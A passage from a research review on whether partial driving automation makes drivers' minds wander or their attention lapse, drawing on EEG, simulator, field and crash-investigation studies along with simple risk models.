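| Alpha power (8 to 12 cycles a second), toward the back of the head | Less attention to the outside world | Mental fatigue, closed eyes |
| Theta power (4 to 8 cycles a second), at the front of the head | More mental workload | Mental fatigue, hard thinking about any subject |

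None of these signals shows what a driver is thinking about. A driver working out how to merge and a driver rehearsing a job interview are both thinking hard, so both might show high theta power. Low alpha power suggests that a driver is attending to something she sees, which could be the road or a billboard.

The signals can still be related to mind wandering on average. Voinea and colleagues describe a simulator study in which people manually drove a monotonous freeway over several days while answering probes. Alpha power was higher when drivers reported mind wandering, but the researchers needed those reports to know which periods to compare.

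Gaze is not a reliable substitute either. In *Driven to Distraction* (2024), 14 people took an automated drive through New York in virtual reality. At one traffic light, the participant most often focused on the drive checked the light 10 times, while the one whose mind wandered most checked it once. Yet both followed the pedestrians with their eyes.

Software can also guess from steering, speed and braking whether a driver's mind is wandering. Voinea and colleagues report accuracies of up to 80% in simulators, but even always guessing "wandering" would have been right about 63% of the time with Burdett's commuters. The method is of little use at Level 2, where the car does most of the steering and braking.

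### Road studies of cars that also steer

Biondi, Lohani and colleagues (2018) ran the highway experiment mentioned earlier, in which 22 drivers pressed a button whenever a motor vibrated. The drivers responded more slowly when the automation was on. According to *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025), their heart rate variability was also higher. These results suggest that the drivers were less alert. They may have been daydreaming, or just relaxed or bored.

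Two members of that team later took part in a larger study that reached a more reassuring conclusion. David Strayer, Joel Cooper and colleagues (2020) tested 71 drivers in four car models with Level 2 automation, on one fairly straight interstate and one curvy one. The sponsor's summary, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driver's Arousal and Workload under Partial Vehicle Automation* (2020), reports that drivers again responded to the vibration more slowly and missed it more often with the automation on. But their alpha power was lower than in manual driving, and the researchers concluded that drivers were paying more attention to the road.

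The two studies show why slow responses are ambiguous. A driver may miss a vibration because her mind has wandered, or because she is watching the car so carefully that she has little attention left for the button. The alpha result supports the second explanation, at least for Strayer's drivers, who also rated automated driving as more exciting than manual driving and said it made them more nervous.

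That nervousness may not last. Most participants were new to the technology, and more than 80% of the drivers said they would not feel comfortable using the system without monitoring it closely. The researchers had also trained the participants, banned phones, and kept an investigator in the passenger seat throughout. An owner who drives alone and has used the car for a year may feel differently.

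A later study from the same group did not reproduce the difference in alpha power. *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0* (McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 commuters on the same two interstates, before and after six weeks of practice. Drivers again responded to the vibration more slowly with the automation on, as in the earlier study. But neither alpha nor theta power differed significantly between automated and manual driving. Alpha power was slightly lower on the curvier road, so the measure could detect at least one difference.

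The evidence that automation makes drivers more attentive is therefore weak. But neither EEG study found the rise in alpha power expected if drivers were turning their attention inward. The button task itself may have helped prevent that rise.

One road study, *Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022), did ask Level 2 drivers about their thoughts. Participants drove a Mercedes-Benz for an hour with its Level 2 system either on or off. A vehicle with an oversized pink teddy bear on its back overtook them three times. Afterwards the researchers asked them what they remembered about the bear and how many times their minds had wandered.

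Participants who already knew Level 2 systems remembered the bear better if they had driven with the system on, but those new to such systems generally remembered the bear worse if they had driven with it on. Participants who remembered the bear better also looked around more widely and, surprisingly, reported more episodes of mind wandering.

This might mean that experienced users had enough spare attention both to daydream and to notice a strange vehicle. Memory could also explain it, because someone who remembers the bear well may also be better at remembering her own stray thoughts. The number of episodes is also a poor measure of how long people's minds wandered, since a driver might count 40 minutes of planning a holiday as one episode and six passing thoughts as six. The study is good evidence that familiarity with the system matters, but it does not show that automation makes minds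 wander more.

It also complicates the use of gaze as a sign of mind wandering. In simulator studies of manual driving, people looked around less widely when their minds wandered, but in this study the people who reported more mind wandering tended to look around more. The findings may not conflict, because the simulator studies mainly compared moments when drivers' minds were wandering with moments when they weren't, while this study compared people who reported more wandering with people who reported less.

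### Simulators point the other way

The strongest evidence that automation lowers alertness comes from simulators. Scanlon and colleagues had 28 people complete two one-hour simulated drives, one manual and one in which they only monitored the car. Alpha, beta and theta power were all higher in the automated drive, and the drivers' eyes were closed for a larger percentage of the time. Beta is a faster rhythm than alpha and theta, and it tends to rise when people need more effort to stay attentive. All four measures increased over time in both drives.

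The researchers interpret these changes as fatigue and declining vigilance. The eye closure supports this interpretation, because drivers close their eyes when they are sleepy but not necessarily when their minds wander. The drive was also long and monotonous, and because nobody could get hurt, participants had less reason to fight tiredness than they would on a highway.

A 2015 simulator study of 20 people by Körber and colleagues can't show whether automated or manual driving produces more mind wandering, because it had no manual drive for comparison, according to a table in the review *Underload on the Road*. The review still cites the study when it states that drivers report more mind wandering after automated driving than after manual driving.

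### Spare capacity, dull roads or a sense of safety

The usual explanation for mind wandering with automation is underload, a state in which a task demands so little that people do it badly. *Underload on the Road* describes two ways a supervising driver's monitoring can then fail. In passive fatigue, the effort of paying attention to an undemanding task gradually uses up her capacity for attention. In mind wandering, her attention turns to her own thoughts, perhaps to avoid boredom.

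Psychologists disagree about how the second process works. According to the theory of perceptual decoupling, mind wandering uses the same limited mental resources as a demanding task. Automation would free some of those resources, which mind wandering would then use. According to a rival theory, the mind wanders when a person's control over their attention fails, which happens more often when they are tired or drunk. If so, automation would cause mind wandering mainly by tiring the driver.

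It may also be that automation has little to do with mind wandering. Drivers tend to use automation on dull roads, where they might have daydreamed just as much without it.

A third explanation is that drivers adjust their attention to how much they think the situation requires. Burdett describes a similar idea, the context regulation hypothesis, which holds that people focus when a task is demanding and let their minds wander when it isn't. On this view, a driver whose car is steering itself daydreams only once she believes it is safe to do so, though this need not be a conscious decision.

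The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Comparison | Spare capacity | Dull road | Sense of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same road, automation on or off | More wandering with it on | No difference | More wandering only if the driver trusts the system |
| Curvy road or straight, automation on | Little difference if the car handles both | Less wandering on the curvy road | Less wandering where the driver doubts the car |
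| New user or experienced user | Similar increase for both | No difference | Larger increase for the experienced user |

The Virginia experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the spare-capacity explanation. Cruise control gave drivers less to do on the same road, yet their minds did not wander more. The explanation could still hold if steering took up enough attention to keep drivers focused, or if monitoring an unfamiliar system used whatever capacity the cruise control had freed.

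For her other road study, Burdett accompanied 25 drivers on a familiar 25 km urban route and asked them at 15 chosen places what they were thinking about. Their minds were more likely to wander on slower, quieter and simpler stretches, and least likely to wander at roundabouts. They were driving manually, so the pattern can occur without automation. But the study can't separate the effect of dullness from that of feeling safe, because a quiet street is dull and also feels safe.

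Simulators can hold the road constant, and their results suggest that the road doesn't explain everything. Scanlon's participants showed more signs of fatigue when the car drove, although both drives were monotonous. In another experiment, described in a review by Voinea and colleagues, Amre and Steelman (2023) showed 80 young drivers a 15-minute dashcam video as if they were supervising a Level 2 car. They told some to keep their hands on a wheel and others to keep their eyes on the road. The review reports that mind wandering during a critical part of the video was 34% in the hands-on group and 66% in the eyes-on-road group.

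These percentages add up to 100, so they may be each group's share of all the reports rather than the rate within each group. Either way, if the groups were the same size, mind wandering was about twice as common without hands on the wheel. Everyone watched the same video, so a dull road can't explain the difference. The difference is also hard to explain by spare mental capacity, because holding a wheel while watching a video doesn't use much. Perhaps holding the wheel reminded people that they were supposed to be driving.

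The sense-of-safety explanation best fits the contrast between roads and simulators. In a simulator, a person can safely stop paying attention. The drivers in the Virginia and Utah experiments, who were on a real highway in an unfamiliar car, showed signs of alertness or reported feeling nervous. Strayer's drivers also tended to pay more attention on the curvy interstate, and 65% of them were uncomfortable giving up control on curvy and hilly roads.

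This support is indirect, because simulators differ from real roads in other ways besides danger. None of these experiments deliberately varied how safe drivers felt while keeping the road and the automation the same. The most useful test would be to probe the thoughts of experienced owners on a road they know well, with the researchers choosing when the system is on. If feeling safe makes drivers' minds wander, these owners' minds should wander more with the system on, even though the minds of the newcomers in Virginia did not.

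## Do lapses grow as drivers come to trust a system that rarely fails?

Lapses often increase during people's first weeks with partial automation, but not in every group researchers have followed. Some of the increase also appears when the same people drive manually, so automation can't be the only cause. The role of trust is unclear because the road studies mostly measured how long people had been driving the car rather than how much they trusted it.

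### Complacency in the laboratory

The theory of automation complacency comes from aviation. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice.

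The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose routine kept switching.

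This comparison is between steady and changing automation rather than good and bad automation, so it doesn't show that people watch a system less the better it gets, although writers often cite it for that. The result may arise because a changing system keeps reminding people that it can fail.

When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. In this experiment, complacency appeared only when other tasks competed for attention. A Level 2 driver officially has one task, but she can easily add another by picking up her phone. The experiment's result seems to conflict with Mackworth's finding that radar operators got worse at monitoring within minutes, even with no other task. Perhaps the routine's failures were easier to see than a faint signal on a radar screen.

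Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They attribute complacency mainly to how people divide their attention. If they are right, Uber could not have expected experience alone to keep its test operators watching the road.

But complacency could persist despite practice without growing. The 1993 effect took about 20 minutes to appear, so applying it to a driver's sixth month with a car is an extrapolation that only road studies can test.

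### When looking less makes sense

Critics of the theory can reply that nobody should watch a reliable system as closely as an unreliable one, because watching takes effort that a person could use for something else. A low detection rate doesn't by itself show that monitoring is insufficient, because that judgment requires a standard for how much monitoring is enough.

In a simple invented model, failures occur at a rate of *r* per second, and each does harm *h* for every second it goes unnoticed. The operator checks every *T* seconds, and each check takes effort *c*. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 seconds on average, so harm and effort together average *rhT*/2 + *c*/*T* per second. This total is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*rh*).

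If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes 10 times longer. An operator who used to check every 2 seconds should now check every 20. She takes 10 times as long to notice each failure, but the total harm still falls by 90%. An experimenter who measured only how quickly she noticed failures would call her complacent, even though her checking interval is optimal under the model.

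The model suits a slow process, such as a tank gradually overheating, much better than it suits driving. At 70 mph a car covers more than 2,000 feet in 20 seconds. If it is heading for a stopped lorry, the harm from inattention is severe and comes all at once, when the driver runs out of time to brake, rather than building up steadily with each second. Other people can also be harmed, as in the Tempe crash.

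The argument also doesn't fully explain the 1993 result. Some participants with constant automation had a routine with low reliability throughout, so they had good reason to keep checking it.

### What a clean record tells a driver

Experience can make even a driver who reasons carefully too confident in the system. Pierre-Simon Laplace's 18th-century rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has not happened yet. The rule assumes that every trip has the same unknown chance *p* of a failure, that trips are independent, and that the driver initially considers every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. The chance of *n* trips without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging the values of *p*, each weighted by that chance, gives an estimated chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that the next trip will have a failure.

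| Trips so far, all without a failure | Estimated chance of a failure on the next trip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 500 | 0.2% |

The estimated risk falls by about seven-eighths between the 10th trip and the 100th. The true risk may not have changed, but the driver can easily mistake learning more about the car for the car becoming safer.

If the true risk of failure is 1 in 10,000 trips, a driver who uses the rule after 500 trips without a failure will overestimate the risk by a factor of 20. It is still a mistake to stop watching because the estimate is small. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year in such a car has a 95% chance of getting through the year without a failure, but if a million people each make two trips a day in these cars, there will be about 200 failures every day.

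The assumptions are also unrealistic, and some of the errors make the estimate too low. Trips differ, as BlueCruise's limit with stationary vehicles shows, and software updates can change the risk overnight.

The rule also depends on the driver noticing every failure. If the car drifts toward a barrier and corrects itself while she is reading a message, she will count the trip as free of failures. The less she watches, the more reliable the car will seem to her, which gives her another reason to watch less.

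### A month in a borrowed Volvo

The best-known evidence that drivers' attention declines over weeks comes from IIHS and MIT. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gave results for 20 people who borrowed one of two models for about a month. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control, and ten drove a Volvo S90 that also had Pilot Assist. The researchers later found errors in how they had coded the Volvo video, so they recoded all of it. They left out the Evoque drivers, whose footage had not gone through the same checks.

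The published paper, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), therefore covers only the ten Volvo drivers. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues counted a driver as disengaged if they were handling a phone or the car's electronics, or had both hands off the wheel. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to be disengaged. When they used cruise control alone, they were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less often. However, IIHS notes that only four of the ten kept using cruise control by itself, and not often.

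According to the corrected announcement, drivers were more than 3 times as likely to be disengaged after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel. The second figure probably compares Pilot Assist with manual driving instead, as the hands-off figures do in the original announcement and in the later three-group study by Reagan and colleagues, where these ten drivers are group A. In that study, the odds of having both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month were 17.4 times the odds in manual driving (95% interval 3.4 to 88) and 9.6 times the odds with Pilot Assist in the first half (2.7 to 33).

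Both increases are statistically significant, but they come from very little driving. In the footage the researchers analysed, Group A used Pilot Assist for 1.0 hour in the second half of the month. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that hour, or just under 4 minutes. The average episode lasted 11 seconds, so there were about 20 episodes among ten people.

In the three-group study, the researchers repeated the same analysis with two more sets of drivers, which makes it a broader test. The figures are the shares of time drivers spent on all hand-and-eye tasks, from typing on a phone to eating. The odds ratios compare weeks 3 and 4 with weeks 1 and 2.

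| | Share of time, first half / second half | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, Pilot Assist | 5.7% / 18.8% | 3.28 (0.96 to 11.2) |
| Group A, manual | 12.1% / 16.8% | 1.39 (1.04 to 1.85) |
| Group B, Pilot Assist | 7.4% / 24.7% | 4.37 (1.20 to 15.8) |
| Group B, manual | 12.8% / 9.6% | 0.87 (0.59 to 1.30) |
| Group C, Pilot Assist | 31.8% / 33.7% | 0.91 (0.69 to 1.21) |
| Group C, manual | 15.2% / 18.7% | 1.53 (1.26 to 1.86) |

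(The odds ratios come from a model that allows for repeated observations of the same driver, so they don't have to match the raw shares. This is why group C's ratio is slightly below 1 although its share rose.)

In groups A and B, side tasks with Pilot Assist more than tripled, although chance could explain the increase in group A. Group C showed no increase with Pilot Assist, but its drivers were already doing side tasks nearly a third of the time in the first two weeks.

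Growing trust alone does not easily explain the changes in phone use either. Group A typed on or otherwise manipulated a phone for 1.3% of its Pilot Assist time in the first half of the month and 6.3% in the second. The interval around that increase runs from a factor of 0.04 to 1,065, so the data are compatible with anything from a steep fall to a thousandfold rise. The same drivers' odds of manipulating a phone during manual driving also rose, by a factor of 4 (2.8 to 5.6). In group B, use of phones and car controls with Pilot Assist fell.

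Group C may have gone through the same change faster. Its nine drivers averaged about two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, while group A's drivers averaged about 16 minutes each in the whole month. If lapses grow with hours of use rather than with elapsed time, most of group C's increase could have happened in the first few days, and an average over two weeks would hide it. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), similarly suggests that a lot of driving on roads where the system works well may have led to an earlier increase in distraction. It is also possible that group C's drivers were more willing to do other things at the wheel from the start.

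A group's average can also rise without any driver becoming less attentive. Suppose a cautious driver spends 5% of her automated driving on side tasks and a relaxed one spends 25%. If they use the system equally, the average is 15%. If the cautious driver then stops using the system, the average rises to 25%. Something like this may have happened in the Volvo study. Drivers used the automation less in the second half of the month, and Reagan and colleagues thought that cautious users who gave up on Pilot Assist had probably made the 2021 result more pronounced.

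### Six to eight weeks in Utah

The Utah commuters were recorded for longer, and their data allow a better comparison with manual driving because the researchers told them to leave the automation off one day a week. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a report for the AAA Foundation, combines the button-press and brain-wave experiments, the commuting videos, and a series of surveys of the same 30 people.

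None of the participants had used Level 2 automation before the first session. These are their average response times to the vibrating motor, before and after the weeks of commuting:

| | First session | After 6 to 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight interstate, automation on | 476 ms | 439 ms |
| Straight interstate, manual | 431 ms | 419 ms |
| Curvy interstate, automation on | 483 ms | 479 ms |
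| Curvy interstate, manual | 435 ms | 434 ms |

On the straight interstate, automation slowed responses by 45 milliseconds at first and by only 20 after weeks of practice. On the curvy one, the slowing hardly changed, going from 48 to 45 milliseconds. Strayer and colleagues again take slower responses as a sign of more attention to driving, so they conclude that drivers came to pay less attention with the automation on, at least on the straight interstate.

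The same pattern could be a harmless effect of practice. A driver who has learned what the car does in traffic may monitor it just as well with less effort, leaving her more attention for the button. The brain waves don't show that drivers became less engaged, since neither alpha nor theta power changed significantly between the sessions, with the automation on or off. The number of vibrations drivers missed didn't change significantly either.

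The reported statistics probably make the change in response times look more certain than it is. The analysis drew on almost 60,000 button presses, but these came from only 30 people. The model accounted for differences in people's overall speed, but not for differences in how much practice affected them. If practice did affect some people more than others, the true margin of error is wider than reported.

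The commuting videos answer the question more directly. Drivers texted more, used their smartphones more and did more tasks with their hands and eyes as the weeks went on. All of these trends were statistically significant. But they did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving, so the researchers doubt that over-reliance on the automation caused them. (For side tasks as a whole, the report does give a significant p value of 0.03 for such a difference. That is probably a misprint for 0.31, because the accompanying test statistic of 1.18 is far too small to be significant.)

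The study could still have missed a difference, especially because the footage covered fewer drivers toward the end, falling from 30 in the third week to 17 in the seventh and 12 in the eighth. But the result challenges the idea that automation alone makes people careless. Researchers who had filmed these commuters only with the automation on would have seen a clear increase in texting and might well have attributed it to the system.

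Fidgeting, a weak sign of mind wandering, also increased over the weeks, whether or not the automation was on. Visible tiredness did not change, and neither did the share of driving that people did with the automation or how quickly they turned it back on after it had switched off.

System warnings did become more frequent. Some drivers never received one, while others received between about one every half hour and nearly two a minute. Strayer and colleagues suggest that drivers had begun to monitor in a more relaxed way. But 29 of the 30 drove cars that issued warnings when the steering wheel sensed too little force from the driver's hands. Only the remaining car, a Cadillac, had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes. The increase therefore mainly shows that people held the wheel less. In Ford's study of Tesla owners, where people kept their hands was a poor indicator of where they looked.

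*Finding windows of opportunity* provides better evidence about gaze. Drivers new to Autopilot looked away from the road more as their first month went on, but they also learned to respond to alerts faster.

### Was it trust?

According to the IIHS announcement, drivers fidget with electronics more "as they develop trust". The researchers surveyed participants about their attitudes to technology before and after the month, but their video analysis compared two halves of the month and did not include any measure of trust. The analysis of the Utah videos likewise used the week of the study rather than a measure of trust. Other things that change over a month could explain the results just as well.

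Lapses may also increase because the novelty of being filmed wears off, or because drivers get used to a borrowed car and can find its controls without thinking. If either explanation is right, lapses should increase in manual driving too, as they did in Utah and as phone manipulation did in group A. Neither explanation easily accounts for group B, where side tasks increased with Pilot Assist but not without it.

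Drivers also learn where the system works well. For example, a commuter might find that the car handles one stretch of interstate perfectly but drifts at a particular exit, and save her messages for the good stretch. The Utah response times fit this explanation, because they changed mainly on the straight road. This selective trust is less dangerous than trusting the car everywhere, but she could still be unprepared if a lorry has broken down on the good stretch.

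Habit is harder to distinguish from trust. A driver may first pick up her phone because she has decided that the car can cope, and later do it at the same place every morning out of habit. A frightening mistake by the car should make her put the phone away if she was relying on trust, but may not if she was acting from habit. None of these road studies tested how lapses change after such a mistake.

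Dunn and colleagues proposed that drivers start in a learning phase, when they don't fully trust the system and avoid other tasks, and then enter an integration phase, when they become willing to divert attention from the road. This would explain why, in their study, inexperienced drivers who borrowed cars did fewer side tasks with the automation on, while owners did more. But the borrowers and owners were different people driving different cars, and Strayer and colleagues note that no single study has demonstrated both phases. Groups A and B seem to fit the pattern, but group C and the Utah commuters do not.

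In the Utah researchers' surveys, participants said they trusted the automation but kept monitoring it in case they had to take over. To the researchers' surprise, trust in automated systems did not influence how people rated the automation or their experience of driving with it. This doesn't rule out that trust affects lapses, since someone can find a system pleasant and still watch it carefully.

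The participants also said they became increasingly comfortable letting their minds wander as they got to know the system. These reports do not show how often their minds wandered, but they do suggest that the nervousness of newcomers in short experiments wears off within weeks.

### What Tesla users say about trust

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) is based on interviews with 103 users of Autopilot, most of whom also had a test version of Full Self-Driving. Tesla had emailed users of the test version to warn them that it might malfunction at the worst possible moment and that they should avoid complacency.

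The users said their trust depended on the place and the software. Some switched the automation off on unfamiliar roads because they had no experience of how it behaved there. Others took over when they expected it to fail and trusted their own driving more. Some stopped using it for a while after it braked suddenly for no reason. After an update, some tested the new version's limits, and others stopped using it temporarily because of bugs.

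These accounts are evidence that trust does not grow steadily with mileage, since one bad experience can reduce it and a new version of the software can partly reset it. They also suggest that a single questionnaire score for "trust in automation" may miss important differences between situations, since the same driver can trust the car on the way to work and distrust it in an unfamiliar city.

Users can also describe their own complacency. Nordhoff and De Winter cite an earlier paper from the same project, which indicates that Autopilot users may become complacent and let their minds wander while driving, manipulate the steering wheel to fake attentiveness, or even sleep.

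Interviews are weak evidence about how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% of participants were men and 30% were engineers. Such enthusiasts probably know more than most owners about what the software can't do, and may also be more willing to experiment with it. Participants were also recalling past experiences. A user who says he gradually came to trust the car may be right, but he may also be giving a neat account of a change he barely noticed. The question about switching the automation off would also tend to prompt reasons for distrust.

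### Minutes, weeks and years

Researchers have studied changes over minutes most thoroughly. Drivers look away more as soon as they turn the automation on, which is too soon for a change in trust to explain it. Laboratory and simulator studies show monitoring getting worse over the following 20 minutes to an hour. Only a few small road studies have examined changes over weeks, and their results are mixed. John Krafcik's account of Google's employee trials describes serious lapses but gives no measurements of how they developed.

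The longest time scale is years of ownership, during which the software also improves. None of these studies followed the same drivers for that long. The Virginia owners kept their cars for about a year, but the analysis compared automated with manual driving and did not compare the start of the year with the end.

Volvo's two updates during the IIHS and MIT study come closest to a test of the effect of improving software. After the first, in June 2017, a researcher who knew the system found that it kept steering in places where it used to drop out, such as tunnels, curves and exits without lane lines. The second, in July 2018, made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. Reagan and colleagues found no significant difference in how much groups A and B used automation, although group B should have used Pilot Assist more if smoother steering were enough to make people rely on a system.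 Group C used automation more, but its drivers were recruited and trained differently, so its behaviour can't show what effect the software had.

Owners may hardly notice even a large improvement. Suppose a car fails once in 1,000 trips and an update reduces that to once in 10,000. A commuter who makes 500 trips a year would have a 61% chance of a year without failures before the update and a 95% chance after it. Most people would see no failures in a year either way, so they would learn little about the difference from their own experience. Their trust would have to come largely from what friends, reviewers or the manufacturer told them.

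If a software update cuts failures from one in 1,000 trips to one in 10,000, its effect on safety depends on how much less drivers watch. If they used to miss 5% of failures and now miss 50%, they still miss one every 20,000 trips. If they now miss fewer than half, they are safer with the new software, even though they have become worse supervisors.

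## How much do these lapses add to the risk of a crash?

Crash-rate and insurance studies can't measure how much risk lapses add, because they don't record whether drivers were paying attention. They have found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but they are too imprecise to rule out a benefit or a harm. Investigations of individual crashes show that lapses can be deadly, but not how much they raise the risk of a crash.

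### Two things have to go wrong

When a human supervises the automation, harm usually occurs only if the system fails to handle a hazard while the supervisor is inattentive. In Tempe, the software failed to identify Herzberg, and Vasquez was looking down during the 2 to 4 seconds when she could have responded. If system failures and inattention are independent, the rate of unsupervised failures is the failure rate multiplied by the share of time the driver is inattentive.

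Suppose a system fails once every 100 hours and its driver is inattentive 10% of the time. She will miss one failure every 1,000 hours. If a software update then cuts failures to one every 1,000 hours, and she relaxes until she is inattentive 34% of the time, the share of time Vasquez spent looking down, she will miss one failure about every 2,900 hours.

If the driver had stayed as attentive as before, she would have missed one failure in 10,000 hours. Because she became complacent, her rate of missed failures falls to a third of what it was instead of a tenth. Even if she stopped watching altogether, the rate would only return to one in 1,000 hours.

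This changes if failures and lapses are related. Drivers may watch more closely where they expect trouble, as some of the Tesla users interviewed by Nordhoff and De Winter did. They may also relax where the car has always coped. These invented cases all assume the updated system, which fails once in 1,000 hours:

| How failures and lapses are related | Chance the driver is inattentive when a failure occurs | Unsupervised failures |
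|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 34% | One in 2,900 hours |
| Failures come mostly where drivers are alert | 5% | One in 20,000 hours |
| Failures come mostly where drivers relax | 80% | One in 1,250 hours |

An update can shift a driver toward the last case without changing her behaviour. Suppose the old system failed ten times in 1,000 hours, nine times in roadworks, where she was inattentive 5% of the time, and once on the open highway, where she was inattentive 55% of the time. On average, she missed one failure in 1,000 hours. If engineers fix all the failures in roadworks, the system fails a tenth as often, but she still misses one failure in about 1,800 hours. If she then stops watching on the open highway, she misses one in 1,000 hours again, as she did before the update. Had she been more careful in roadworks before the update, she would now miss more failures than she did then.

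### Drivers who were looking and still crashed

The calculation assumes that an attentive driver deals with every failure. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested this assumption with 106 Volvo employees on a Swedish test track (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). Each participant supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved aside, revealing a stationary balloon car or a filled garbage bag about 3 seconds ahead. Participants could also have glimpsed the obstacle on a curve several seconds earlier, before the car in front hid it again.

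For the first 30 participants, the test car braked by itself. The researchers told them to supervise it but gave them no reminders. More than a third looked away for over 8 seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76 participants, the car did nothing to avoid the obstacle. They received reminders if they looked away too much, and 60 had also received training on which obstacles the car would not detect. The reminders kept their eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle.

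Judging by the reported percentages, 15 of those 21 never looked away from the road in the last 5 seconds. Many said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. A system that checked only where they were looking would have rated those 15 attentive just before they crashed.

Drivers who crashed were still more likely to have looked away. Among the 60 trained participants, 38% of those who crashed looked away at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) cites a further analysis in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road earlier in the drive. That analysis also linked crashing to slow responses to reminders and, more surprisingly, to gaze that stayed unusually fixed on the road ahead.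 Camera recordings of a driver's glances over half an hour may therefore be more useful for predicting a crash than recordings of the last few seconds.

Pipkorn and colleagues studied the same 76 participants and found that requiring hands on the wheel did not make them respond sooner. Everyone who crashed reported high trust in the car. But participants rated their trust after encountering the obstacle, a garbage bag, so those who hit it may have reported high trust to explain why they hadn't braked.

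The 28% shouldn't be applied to public roads, because the obstacles were harmless and a backup driver was aboard. The experiment also had no comparison with manual driving, so it can't show how many of these people would have crashed without the automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, did make that comparison and found that drivers began to brake or steer later, and came closer to a collision, with the automation on than when driving manually.

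The simple calculation leaves out failures that drivers mishandle while watching the road, as some did on the track. If the driver in the invented example also mishandles 28% of the failures that occur while she is watching, the updated system has an unhandled failure about once every 1,900 hours instead of every 2,900. Keeping drivers' eyes on the road would not remove all of that risk, because some of it comes from drivers who see the hazard and wait for the car to respond.

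### Williston, Culver City and Mountain View

Three earlier crashes of Teslas on Autopilot show how hard it is to establish what a driver was doing.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S hit a truck crossing its path in Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. The car had no event data recorder, so the NTSB relied on Tesla to retrieve and interpret the car's logs. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the steering wheel had detected Brown's hands for a total of 25 seconds. The system had displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel. Brown last touched the controls almost two minutes before the crash, when he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph, and he never braked.

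The NTSB cited the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's "inattention due to over-reliance on vehicle automation", Automotive Fleet reported. But investigators could not determine why he was inattentive, according to the findings reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*. The logs tracked his hands but not his eyes. He might have been looking at something in the car or daydreaming. Given the Swedish experiment, he could also conceivably have seen the truck and expected the car to brake.

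Investigators had more evidence about a crash in Culver City, California, where a Model S hit a parked fire truck in January 2018 and nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* includes both the driver's account and the car's data. The driver said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel on his way to work. He told a police officer that the radio had distracted him, but later told the NTSB that he might or might not have been changing it. A witness in the next lane thought he was looking down at a phone or another device in his left hand, but he denied using his phone. Phone records ruled out calls and texts in the minutes before the crash, but couldn't show whether he was handling the phone or using an app.

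Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time. He said he usually kept a light touch on the wheel, which the sensor may have missed. Three to four seconds before the crash, the vehicle in front changed lanes, much as the lead car did on the Swedish track. The Tesla then sped up from 21 to 31 mph because it no longer detected a vehicle to follow. The driver noticed the lane change but did not see the fire truck. The NTSB attributed his lack of response to inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, and also blamed the system's design for letting him disengage from driving.

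In March 2018, a 38-year-old man died in Mountain View, California, when his Model X hit a crash attenuator, a cushion that shields the end of a highway barrier. Investigators concluded in NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) that a game on his phone had probably distracted him, because phone logs showed that the game was active during the drive. The evidence of a specific distraction is stronger here than in the other two cases, although the logs don't prove that he was looking at the game in the final seconds.

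None of these investigations had a recording of the driver's gaze like those from Tempe and the later BlueCruise crashes. Even perfect recordings of crashes would not measure the added risk, because researchers also need to know how often drivers are inattentive when they don't crash. Suppose drivers are inattentive in 80% of crashes. If they are also inattentive for 80% of their other driving time, inattention has no apparent effect. If they are inattentive for only 34% of it, their crash rate per hour is almost eight times as high when they are inattentive as when they are attentive.

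Dunn and colleagues' Virginia recordings allow a rough comparison of this kind. With automation on, borrowers were doing a side task in 71% of the 24 crashes and near-crashes, compared with 60% of ordinary clips. The difference suggests added risk, but it could easily be due to chance, and the events and clips did not all involve the same kind of automation. The evidence is much stronger for manual driving, where naturalistic research has found that looking away for more than 2 seconds in total at least doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. It is uncertain how well this finding applies to a car that keeps steering and braking while the driver looks away.

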